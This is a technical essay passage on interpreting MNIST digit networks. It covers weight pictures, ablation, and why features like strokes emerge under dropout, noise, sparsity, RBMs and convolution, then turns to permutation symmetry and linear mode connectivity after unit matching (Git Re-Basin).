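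Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, object that the test used on VGG-16 to judge estimated signals checks only whether any signal remains after the estimate is subtracted. An estimate that contained the whole signal and half the distractor would get a perfect score, because the remainder would still be pure distractor. They propose a stricter test but do not apply it themselves. The weights did badly even on the lenient test, so the objection does not count in their favour.

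All of these methods describe a unit's input. Guerzhoy notes that the meaning of a high activation also depends on how the unit connects to the outputs. A unit that responds to round shapes might count in favour of a 0, against a 1, or both.

A direct test of this is to remove the unit. The program fixes the unit's activation at 0, reruns the test images and counts the new errors for each digit. *DeepTracker* (2018) reports a version of this test on a convolutional network for photographs. Switching off two first-layer filters that the researchers called "dead" didn't affect overall performance, while switching off other filters picked at random added a few thousand errors.

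However, if removing a unit causes no errors, that doesn't prove the unit was idle. When two units do the same job and either is enough, the program may cause errors only when it removes both. Errors after a removal can also be hard to interpret. If a sigmoid unit has an activation near 0.9 on most images, fixing it at 0 gives the next layer values that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the new errors. Fixing the unit at its average activation is less disruptive. Even a clear result, such as forty more errors on 4s and none on other digits, shows only which answers depend on the unit, not what in the image it responds to.

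### Beyond the first layer

A unit in Sanderson's second hidden layer has 16 weights, one for each first-layer unit, and no direct connection to any pixel, so its weights cannot be drawn as a 28 by 28 picture. Adding up the 16 first-layer pictures in proportion to these weights would ignore the sigmoid between the layers. Because of the sigmoid, a first-layer unit reacts strongly to a small change in the image when its activation is near 0.5, and barely reacts when it is close to 0 or 1. These activations vary from image to image, so a pixel's effect on a second-layer unit varies too, and a picture of the second-layer unit's weights would need a new version for each image.

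The other methods can still be used, but their results are harder to interpret. A pattern can relate a second-layer unit to the 16 activations below it, but the meaning of those activations is itself uncertain. It can also relate the unit directly to the pixels, but then a single average has to represent a relation that changes with the image. A unit's top images are easy to find at any depth, but the closer the unit is to the outputs, the more its activation tends to follow whole digits, and the harder it is to tell whether it responds to a stroke or to the digit that contains it.

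### How much of the strangeness is in the picture

The static at the edges of the picture consists of starting values that have no effect on any training digit. Differences between neighbouring weights in the middle of the frame also have no effect where the pixels are always equally bright. Weight decay would remove both. This gives some support to the scikit-learn developers' claim that longer training would make their pictures smoother, provided the program uses weight decay, because training without it never changes the weights of blank pixels.

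Other specks make the network more accurate, although they are not part of what the unit detects. For example, a negative weight beside a positive one may cancel out differences between writers, such as the thickness of the pen.

What remains after these two corrections could be strokes, blobs or whole-digit templates, and neither weight pictures nor patterns alone can be used to tell which. A pixel's value in the pattern is the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by the covariance between its own pixel and the pixel being calculated. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, this sum blurs any set of weights. Even an untrained unit with random weights would have a fairly smooth pattern, and someone looking for strokes might see a curve in it. A fair test on Sanderson's network would mix the patterns of its 16 trained first-layer units with those of 16 untrained ones and ask people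 who don't know which is which to pick out the strokes.

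## Why training to classify does not require strokes, and what makes them appear

The classification loss depends only on the ten outputs, so one set of hidden units is as good as another if the later layers can separate the digits equally well using either. Stroke detectors are one set that works, but there are many others.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have two hidden units and classify three digits. A 9 has a loop and a stem, a 0 has only a loop, and a 1 has only a stem. Let l be 1 if the image has a loop and 0 if it doesn't, and define s the same way for a stem. This example ignores the squeezing function. In network A, one unit outputs l and the other outputs s. In network B, one unit outputs l + s and the other outputs l − s.

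| Output for | What it computes | Weights in network A | Weights in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | l + s − 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | l − s | 1 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | s − l | −1 and 1 | 0 and −1 |

The two networks give the same outputs for every image, so they have the same loss. Network A has a loop detector and a stem detector. Network B has neither, but it contains the same information. For example, half the sum of its two activations is l. Network B uses a distributed code, in which a property of the input corresponds to a combination of activations and each unit helps represent several properties.

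*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that larger networks can also differ in their sensitivity to shapes and textures and still perform well, so accuracy doesn't show how a network solves its task.

### Scrambling the pixels

Choose one random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and apply it to every training and test image. A scrambled 3 looks like static to a person. A fully connected network learns to read the scrambled digits just as well as normal ones, for the following reasons:

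1. Take an untrained network and make a copy of it for the scrambled images. If the reordering moves a pixel from position 300 to position 12, move each first-layer weight for position 300 to position 12 as well. Leave all the other weights and biases alone.
2. Every first-layer unit in the copy now adds up the same products as before, in a different order. The activations, outputs and loss are the same.
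3. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the brightness of its pixel times a factor that depends only on the unit and the layers after it. Both are the same in the two networks, so the weights still correspond after a training step.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later step. At the end, the copy gives each scrambled image the same answer that the first network gives the original image.
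5. If the program draws the starting weights independently from the same bell curve, the rearranged weights are exactly as likely as the originals. Over many seeds, training on scrambled images therefore produces the same range of accuracies.

The fifth step would fail if neighbouring pixels started with similar weights, since the rearranged weights would then be an unlikely draw.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, state the general condition. Let A be a training program, g a transformation of the images, and A(data)(x) the answer of the trained network for an image x. The program is indifferent to g if

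A(transformed data)(g(x)) = A(data)(x)

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution over random seeds. For Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, this holds for any reordering of the pixels if the program draws the first-layer weights independently. For plain gradient steps from a bell curve, it holds even for rotations, which replace every pixel with a weighted mixture of all 784 while preserving the distances between images. Nielsen's program belongs to this second group. It has no preference for neighbouring pixels, or even for individual pixels over mixtures of them.

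Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tried this on MNIST. His fully connected network got 98.7% of normal test digits right and 98.6% of scrambled ones, and the two accuracies stayed almost identical throughout training.

However, scrambling leaves the correlations between pixels intact. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke still tend to be bright together, even when the reordering moves them far apart. Ivan describes this as local correlations becoming long-range ones. A fully connected network can use both kinds. If such a network learned a stroke detector from normal digits, its counterpart trained on scrambled digits would have the same detector with its weights scattered across the frame.

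The scrambling argument shows that there is no built-in preference for connected shapes, but a network could still learn strokes. Sanderson's explanation, that training doesn't use information about which pixels are next to each other, is incomplete because the same is true of several networks, described below, that do learn strokes. A classifier can learn strokes from the correlations between pixels, but its loss does little to encourage representing each stroke in a separate unit.

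The training data can make some difference. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks trained to classify don't normally develop units that respond to one small region unless researchers add specially designed penalties. Such units did appear without the penalties in an artificial classification task whose images had non-Gaussian local structure, meaning that average brightness and correlations between pairs of pixels did not fully describe it. MNIST is also non-Gaussian, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so non-Gaussian data alone is probably not enough to produce strokes.

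### Single units and random directions

Some units respond to several unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports one such unit in a fully connected layer of a network for photographs. Searches for the image that would activate it most strongly kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a possible explanation, that networks spread features over many units. One version of this idea is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. If a layer of 16 units represents 30 useful features, some of them have to share units. Sharing causes interference, because a unit active for one feature also adds a little to the evidence for others. Non-linear functions such as the ReLU can suppress small amounts of this interference.

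If features are combinations of units, it makes sense to look at directions. A direction is a list of weights v₁ to vₙ, one for each unit in a layer, and an image's score along it is

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. When random directions in their MNIST network picked out images with as much in common as single units did, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between the two in high layers.

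They judged this by eye, and random directions might look meaningful because a network that classifies well gives similar activations to images of the same digit. The images that score highest along almost any direction therefore tend to show the same one or two digits.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a count. They used photographs in which people had labelled the regions belonging to 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with the labelled regions:

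score = area in both / area in either

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. Applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, a convolutional network for photographs, made each new unit a random combination of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

If single units were no different from random directions, the count would have stayed about the same. One of their examples also shows why judging by eye is risky. The images that scored highest along one random combination looked like a consistent set of heads, but across the whole collection that combination matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

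The rotation did not make the network worse at classifying, because the next layer can undo it by applying the reverse rotation first. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of one network from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A layer can therefore lose most of its readable units and remain just as useful for the task.

This experiment weakens the general claim by Szegedy and colleagues but doesn't settle whether it holds for digits. AlexNet learned from photographs of scenes and has many more units than a digit network, and the labelled concepts don't include the parts of a handwritten 3. The experiment also compared units only with random directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that researchers can often find directions that correspond to single features, even when the units don't. Units may therefore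 be easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones.

### Networks that have to draw digits

If the classification loss is the reason strokes are missing, a different loss might produce them. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a network to generate digits. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a layer of pixels and a layer of hidden units, joined by weights that work in both directions. The pixels influence which hidden units are active, and the hidden units influence which pixels are bright. Each combination of pixel values v and activations h has an energy

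E = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σ gᵢvᵢ + Σ U(hⱼ)

and a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ. Here gᵢ sets how readily pixel i turns bright on its own, and U is the cost of activating a hidden unit. If a weight is positive, the energy is lower when its pixel and hidden unit are active together, so that combination is more likely.

Training doesn't use the labels. It makes the training images more probable by repeatedly changing each weight in proportion to

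(average of vᵢhⱼ on real digits) − (average of vᵢhⱼ on generated digits)

With 400 hidden units, the typical weight pictures show small, localised patterns that look like strokes. The published pictures cover only four units, but measurements of the whole layer support them. The effective fraction of non-zero weights fell to about 0.1, or roughly 80 pixels per unit, though no penalty required it. When the machine generated a digit, about 240 of the 400 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. Tubiana and Monasson give no classification accuracy because the machine didn't classify.

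A classifier can ignore any ink that doesn't help to tell the digits apart, but a generator has to account for every pixel. Strokes also suit a generator because it can combine them. If each hidden unit stored a whole digit, 400 units would provide only 400 templates. If each stored a stroke instead, there would be more than 10³³ ways to choose 20 of them. Most of these combinations would not make a digit, but many would make new variants of one. Some of the variants the machine produced closely matched test images it had not been trained on.

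Training a classifier may never change the weights on border pixels, but a generator has to learn to leave those pixels black. Tubiana and Monasson found that they ended up connected to only a few of the generator's hidden units.

They also worked out when a machine with random weights builds images from many features at once. The weights must be sparse, the hidden units must have a threshold, and the pixels must have a suitable tendency to be dark or bright. Without the right settings, the machine either retrieves one stored pattern at a time or activates all its hidden units weakly. The theory predicts that the number of strongly active units is inversely proportional to the fraction of non-zero weights. This agreed well with results from machines they trained on MNIST with different degrees of sparsity.

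### Dropout

Strokes can also appear in a network that only classifies. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which switches off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time the network processes a training image. At test time, all the units are on and the program halves their outgoing weights to compensate.

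Two networks, each with two hidden layers of 500 units, learned different first-layer weights when one was trained with dropout and the other without it. In a random sample of 100 weight pictures from each network, those from the dropout network were simpler and looked like strokes, while those from ordinary training were hard to interpret.

Accuracy also improved, although Hinton and colleagues measured it on other, larger networks. The best published result for an ordinary network was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. Their method also limited the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement.

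Hinton and colleagues use co-adaptation to explain the strokes. In ordinary training, a unit can make mistakes that other units correct. Suppose two units feed the same output with weights of 1, and their activations on some image are 1 + n and 1 − n, where n comes from static in their incoming weights. The static cancels and the output receives 2, but if dropout removes one of the units, the static remains.

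A formula by Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, gives the size of this effect. For a network with linear outputs and a squared loss, dropout on the hidden units adds an average penalty of

q(1 − q) × Σ hᵢ²|wᵢ|²

where q is the probability of keeping a unit and |wᵢ| is the length of its list of outgoing weights. With q = 0.5 and n = 0.8, the penalty for the two units is 0.25 × (1.8² + 0.2²) = 0.82. Without the static it is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5. Dropout therefore gives training a reason to remove static that the original loss ignores.

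But the penalty doesn't favour parts of digits as such. In the loop-and-stem example, both networks have a penalty of 0.75 on a 0 or a 1, but on a 9 the penalty is 1.5 for network A and 1 for network B. Dropout therefore slightly favours network B, which has no stroke detectors. Dropout favours units that are useful on their own, and a unit that separates whole digits can be very useful. The strokes in the pictures probably also depend on the correlations within handwriting.

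### Added noise

Poole and colleagues tested noise in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from the activations of a hidden layer. They trained small autoencoders with 250 hidden units on 10,000 digits, and varied the amount of noise on the pixels and dropout on the hidden units.

Without noise, the autoencoders' features didn't capture interesting structure in the digits. As the pixel noise increased, the features covered larger local patterns. More dropout gave features that resembled long strokes or segments of digits, and combining pixel noise with dropout gave still larger sections. The researchers then used each autoencoder's weights as the starting weights for a classifier. The best classifier came from an autoencoder trained with both kinds of noise.

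They measured accuracy more carefully with 2,000 hidden units. After ordinary supervised training, the classifier that started from a plain autoencoder made 164 test errors. Pixel noise in the autoencoder reduced this to 145, and adding dropout reduced it to 138. When they used dropout in the supervised stage too, the 138 errors fell to 99.

Pixel noise makes it useful to combine neighbouring pixels. Suppose nine pixels in a piece of stroke are equally bright, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A unit that averages all nine reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1. Noise therefore favours spreading weights over pixels that vary together, which in handwriting are usually neighbours.

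Noise that varies pixel brightness also affects pixels that are otherwise always black. Any starting weights left on those pixels then add random variation to the unit's sum, so training tends to shrink them. Dropping pixels doesn't have this effect, because setting a black pixel to 0 leaves it black. Independent pixel noise also brings a unit's filter closer to its pattern, so the weight pictures should be easier to read.

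Accuracy can also improve without dropout. Poole and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 units and no autoencoder stage, and report that adding Gaussian noise to the hidden activations worked better than dropout. The table that appears to cover these runs lists 85 errors with Gaussian noise, 110 with dropout and 154 with neither. They show no pictures of these networks' weights, so we don't know whether the most accurate one had the clearest strokes.

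### Sparsity and non-negative weights

Sparsity can mean that few units are active on any one image, or that each unit has few non-zero weights. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (Ayinde and Zurada, 2018) tested both kinds on autoencoders with 196 hidden units.

Their basic sparse autoencoder had a penalty to keep each unit's average activation ρ close to a target p of 0.05:

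p ln(p/ρ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ρ))

The penalty is 0 at the target and about 0.2 when the average activation is 0.3. Most of the resulting features were major parts of digits or blurred versions of whole digits. This makes sense because each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so a unit with an average activation of 0.05 could be fully active on half of the images of a single digit and inactive on everything else. A unit for a stroke that many digits share would be active too often, so sparse activations alone don't necessarily produce strokes.

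Ayinde and Zurada then added a penalty on negative weights. For each weight w below zero, in both the encoding and the decoding layer, it is

0.0003 × |w| + 0.0015 × w²

and positive weights have no penalty. (The first term is there because the squared term hardly affects small negative weights.) With this change, the features became "tiny strokes and dots", each in a small part of the frame.

The reason is that positive pieces can't erase one another. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for a whole 9. With negative weights, it can draw a 0 by starting with the 9 and subtracting the stem. Without negative weights, any ink a feature adds stays in the picture, so the autoencoder needs a feature for the loop alone. It can then draw the 0 with that feature and the 9 by adding a stem.

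To measure accuracy, Ayinde and Zurada stacked two autoencoders, added an output layer and trained the whole network on the labels. Averaged over ten runs, the network with the penalty on negative weights got 97.4% of digits right, and the one based on the plain sparse autoencoder got 97.7%. Before this final training, the network with the penalty was ahead, at 84.7% to 73.5%. Its separate parts seem to have given the output layer a better starting point, but training on the labels more than made up the difference. The published pictures come from the autoencoder stage, so they may not match the features in the network that reached 97.4%.

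Ayinde and Zurada's results for dropout differ from those of Hinton and colleagues. Their autoencoder with 50% dropout learned features they call fuzzy, and the classifier built from it reached only 96.4% accuracy. The autoencoder had far fewer hidden units than the 500 in Hinton and colleagues' network, and because of dropout it had to reconstruct digits with only about 98 of them at a time. Ayinde and Zurada also found that dropout autoencoders with 100 or fewer hidden units reconstructed digits badly. Dropout may need a large hidden layer to produce clear strokes.

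### Convolution

A convolutional network changes the connections instead of the loss. In Ivan's network, each first-layer unit receives a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which is too small for a loop or a whole digit. The unit can respond only to something like a spot, a corner or a short piece of an edge, and later layers have to combine these. Each set of nine weights is also shared across all positions in the image, so training favours patterns that recur.

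Ivan's results for normal and scrambled images show how much this design depends on the arrangement of the pixels. The table's other two datasets are Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Images | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, scrambled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
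| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

On normal digits, a convolutional network is 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a fully connected one. On scrambled digits it is slightly less accurate, because each patch now contains pixels from scattered parts of the original image. When Ivan spread the inputs of each unit over a wider area, accuracy on scrambled photographs rose to 62%, which fits this explanation.

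The advantage can be much larger on other tasks. Li and colleagues describe a task where the network must decide whether the first or second half of its inputs has the larger sum of squares. They prove that a fully connected network trained by the usual methods needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of inputs, while a suitable convolutional network needs only a fixed number. A wide enough fully connected network could represent the same solution, but it needs far more examples to learn it.

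None of the other changes depends on where the pixels are. Dropout removes units regardless of their position, the penalty on negative weights treats every weight separately, and a restricted Boltzmann machine has no information about which pixels are neighbours. So the scrambling argument applies to these methods too. Networks trained this way on scrambled digits should learn the same strokes, scrambled into scattered dots that no viewer would recognise, and should work just as well.

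### Whether readable pictures describe the computation

One objection to searching for strokes is that two networks can do the same computation while one has a readable picture and the other has static, depending only on how someone arranged the pixels. A picture that looks like a stroke may therefore be more pleasing to look at without better explaining what the network does.

Zhou and colleagues provide some support for the objection. They found that rotating a layer removed most of its readable units without affecting how well later layers could classify. They also trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably. Across different networks, though, those with more object detectors tended to classify new sets of photographs better, so readability and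 accuracy can go together even though one is not a measure of the other.

The picture can also mislead when a unit's weights are all non-negative. The hand-built edge detector in Sanderson's lesson uses negative weights to tell a bar from a thick blob. Without them, a unit's weights may form a perfect picture of a stroke, but the unit will still respond to any blob that covers the stroke. It is therefore not a stroke detector, although the picture correctly shows which ink raises its activation.

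For dropout, the evidence that the network computes with strokes is mostly that the pictures of its units look like strokes. Hinton and colleagues treat these pictures as confirmation that dropout leads to better features, but they don't test whether a unit with a stroke-like picture responds to that stroke in real digits, or whether removing the unit affects the digits that contain the stroke. The gain in accuracy doesn't settle either question, because dropout could improve accuracy by reducing static, whether or not what remains is a stroke.

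The evidence is stronger for the restricted Boltzmann machine. Its hidden units directly influence which pixels are bright, so each unit's weights show what it contributes to a drawing. Tubiana and Monasson also found that the machine's images change gradually, by about the amount their theory predicts, as the set of strongly active units changes. Replacing a few features at a time can turn one digit into another, passing through well-drawn shapes that could be either.

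## How differently wired networks can compute the same function

Networks from two runs of the same training program can seem to have nothing in common when someone compares the units with matching numbers. Some of the difference may be only in the numbering. Unit 5 in one network might do the same job as unit 12 in the other, because the program doesn't assign jobs by number.

### Swapping two units

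Take a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two ReLU units and one output:

| | Weights from the inputs | Bias | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 and −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 1 and 1 | −1 | −2 |

For the input (1, 0.5), unit 1 has an activation of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and unit 2 has an activation of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The output is 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5.

Exchanging the two rows of numbers makes the activations 0.5 and 1.5 and the outgoing weights −2 and 3, so the output is −2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 3.5 again. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because the network adds the same two products in a different order. But the outgoing weights have to move with their units. If they stayed where they were, the output here would be 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.5.

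This is permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it for any hidden layer as

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Here W₁ and b₁ are the layer's incoming weights and biases, W₂ holds its outgoing weights, and P is a matrix that reorders the units.

A layer of 16 units has 16! (about 2.1 × 10¹³) possible orders. Sanderson's 784-16-16-10 network has two such layers, so it has (16!)², or about 4.4 × 10²⁶, wirings that all compute the same function. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each, Ainsworth and colleagues give 10³⁴⁹⁸, which is slightly low, since (512!)³ is about 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹. For comparison, they put the number of atoms in the observable universe at no more than 10⁸².

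Training does not favour one order of units over another, because the program draws every unit's starting weights from the same bell curve and gradient steps follow the same rule for every unit in a layer. The previous section's argument about scrambled pixels therefore also applies to units. Even if two runs of Sanderson's program learned exactly the same 32 hidden units, the chance of the units being in the same order would be one in 4.4 × 10²⁶.

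### Rescaling and flipping

ReLU units have another symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so smaller outgoing weights can offset larger incoming weights. In the example, doubling unit 1's incoming weights from 2 and −1 to 4 and −2 doubles its activation to 3, and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 keeps its contribution at 4.5. Any positive c works, so every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions.

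Weight decay narrows down these equivalent networks by penalising the sum of squared weights. Among the scales that give the same function, this sum is smallest when the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to the same total as the squares of its outgoing weights, so the penalty favours one scale for each unit. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, so the penalty doesn't favour any order.

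The sigmoid units in Sanderson's and Nielsen's networks can't be rescaled like this, but they can be flipped, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Flipping a unit means changing the sign of its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights, then adding each old outgoing weight to the bias of the unit it feeds. The network still computes the same function. Including these flips raises the count for Sanderson's network to about 1.9 × 10³⁶. Flipping a unit also swaps blue and red in its weight picture, so two pictures that look like photographic negatives of each other can belong to equivalent units.

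### Three kinds of difference

Two equally accurate networks can differ in these ways:

- **Order.** They have the same units, numbered differently.
- **Units.** They compute the same function with different units. The loop-and-stem networks in the previous section are an example, since one has units for l and s and the other has units for l + s and l − s.
- **Function.** They give different outputs but get equally many images right. If two networks each make 400 errors on the 10,000 test images, they could disagree on as many as 800.

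Renumbering a network's units can remove only differences in their order. It cannot turn a unit for l into a unit for l + s, and it does not change the network's outputs.

In practice, networks trained with different seeds compute different functions. Ainsworth and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST with different seeds. Their test accuracies were between 98.54% and 98.71%, and their test losses ranged from 0.111 to 0.153. If the networks computed the same function, their losses would be identical.

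### The straight line between two networks

One way to compare two networks is to mix their weights. For every weight and bias, take

(1 − λ) × (value in network A) + λ × (value in network B)

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from A to B. The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of A and B:

barrier = max error(λ) − ½ (error of A + error of B)

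Researchers often use the loss instead of the error. If the barrier is about zero, they call the two networks linearly connected.

A difference in the order of the units is enough to create a barrier. Halfway between the two-unit network above and its swapped copy, averaging makes the two units identical. Each has incoming weights of 1.5 and 0, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For the input (1, 0.5), this averaged network outputs 1, while the two original networks both output 3.5.

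Rescaling weights can also create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 in network A, while in network B the incoming weight is 100 and the outgoing weight is 0.01. The unit contributes the same amount in both networks, but halfway between them the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, which makes its contribution about 25 times too large. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions has no upper limit, in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. A high barrier therefore doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

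Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that differences in the order of their units explain nearly all the barriers researchers find between solutions in practice. They proposed that most solutions that gradient descent reaches would have no barrier between them once their units were suitably reordered. These solutions would then all lie in a single basin of the loss landscape, and the other good basins would be reordered copies of it.

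Their main evidence was that the barriers between separately trained networks looked statistically like the barriers between one network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result could occur if there were several basins, each with its own reordered copies, and barriers between all of them. A more direct test is to find the right order and see whether the barrier disappears.

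### Finding the right order

Nobody can try all 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders, but *Git Re-Basin* describes faster methods. Activation matching works on each hidden layer separately:

1. Run the same training images through both networks and record every unit's activation on every image.
2. Score each possible pair of units, one from A and one from B, by multiplying their activations on each image and adding up the products.
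3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.
4. Renumber B's units to agree with the pairing, and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them.

The pairing with the highest total score can leave out the highest-scoring pair. Suppose A's unit 1 scores 5 with B's unit 1 and 9 with B's unit 2, while A's unit 2 scores 8 with B's unit 1 and 10 with B's unit 2. Choosing the pair that scores 10 leaves a pair that scores 5, for a total of 15. The other pairing totals 9 + 8 = 17. Standard algorithms solve this kind of assignment problem quickly, even for hundreds of units.

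Weight matching doesn't use any images. It looks for the order that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

1. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of the other layers fixed.
2. Score each pair of units by multiplying their corresponding weights, both incoming and outgoing, and adding up the products.
3. Find the best pairing and renumber B's units.
4. Repeat with the other layers, going round until no layer changes.

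The repetition is necessary because renumbering one layer changes which weights correspond in the next. With more than one hidden layer, finding the best order is NP-hard (no known fast method always succeeds), so weight matching finds a good order that may not be the best. It took three seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's units, weight matching recovered the original order exactly in a handful of trials.

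Two independently trained networks are harder to match than a network and its own shuffled copy. Without weight decay, the weights on blank pixels keep their random starting values, which add noise to the weight-matching scores. This noise may matter, since Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that weight matching depends mainly on large weights. Activation matching avoids this problem because blank pixels don't affect activations.

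### The barrier on MNIST

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of fully connected networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. The networks in a pair had different starting weights and batch orders. Without reordering the hidden units, performance became substantially worse along the straight line between the two networks' weights. After reordering the units by either activation matching or weight matching, the loss barrier along the line was zero. With weight matching, networks in the middle of the line had a lower test loss than the two trained networks.

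Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, found the same contrast on MNIST. The average barrier across eight pairs of ordinary fully connected networks was high without reordering and low with it.

A zero barrier in the loss doesn't guarantee a zero barrier in the error. Ainsworth and colleagues also reordered the hidden units of their five MNIST networks to match one another, then averaged all the weights. The averaged network had a test loss of 0.073, lower than any of the five. It made 169 test errors, which is few for a network averaged from five training runs but more than the separate networks' mean of 140.

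The effect appears gradually during training, and Ainsworth and colleagues could not find it in the early stages. This may be partly because weight matching works badly on networks that have trained only briefly. Sharma and colleagues instead found an order for the neurons of two fully trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, then applied it to copies saved earlier in the same runs. The error barrier between the trained networks was around 70 percentage points without reordering. With the order from the end of training, it was between 3 and 8 points at every stage. So a suitable order can exist long before weight matching can find it.

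### Two networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues also built two small networks by hand to show that reordering doesn't always work. The inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1, and the networks should answer yes in the quarter where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each network has two hidden layers, each with two ReLU units, and answers yes when its output is at least 0.

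| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 − x₁ and max(0, −x₂) | max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₂) | minus the sum of the two |
| Network B | max(0, x₁) and 1 + x₂ | max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₂) | minus the sum of the two |

Both networks are always right, and on this square they compute exactly the same function. Network A cuts off the positive values of x₂ in its first layer and the negative values of x₁ in its second, while network B makes the same two cuts in the opposite order.

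The units in each layer have two possible orders, so there are four ways to line up B with A. In two of them, the network halfway along the line outputs no everywhere, and in the other two it outputs yes whenever x₂ is at least as large as x₁. All four halfway networks are wrong on a quarter of the square, so the error barrier is at least 25 percentage points. Reordering only renumbers the units within a layer, so it can't move a calculation from one layer to another.

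The example shows that the right architecture and perfect accuracy aren't enough to put two networks in the same basin. It doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only about solutions that gradient descent finds. If separately trained networks are linearly connected after reordering, part of the reason must be that training favours compatible solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues don't know how it does so.

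### When a unit keeps its place

Matching would be unnecessary if the same unit did the same job in every run. Bürgin and colleagues studied when this happens by fixing some of each unit's weights before training. The fixed weights were in different positions for different units, and their values were the same in every run. Swapping two units is then no longer a symmetry of the network, because each unit has its own fixed weights.

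Setting the fixed weights to zero cut each unit off from some of its inputs. This made little difference on MNIST. The barrier was still high without reordering, and matching lowered it about as much as in ordinary networks. Bürgin and colleagues explain that the inputs are correlated, so a unit that can't receive one pixel can often get the same information from another.

A simplified version of their example has two pixels that always vary together, with pixel 2 a tenth as bright as pixel 1. A unit that receives only pixel 1 with a weight of 1 can produce the same output as a unit that receives only pixel 2 with a weight of 10. Training tends to favour small weights, so the network will usually come to rely on the unit that receives pixel 1. If the two pixels are equally bright, both units need a weight of 1, and the network could come to rely on either.

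Large, random fixed weights worked much better. The barrier on MNIST was low without any reordering, and reordering the units by activation matching barely lowered it further. How well this works depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 independent directions. Halfway between two networks, training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points with 2 directions, 15.7 with 8 and 6.1 with 32. With few directions, many units can replace one another with little loss in performance.

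If a network's fixed weights are much larger than its trainable weights, each unit stays close to its random starting function. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network can't approximate some functions well. Ordinary digit networks have no fixed weights, so comparing unit 7 in two runs is no more informative than comparing two units picked at random.

### When matching fails

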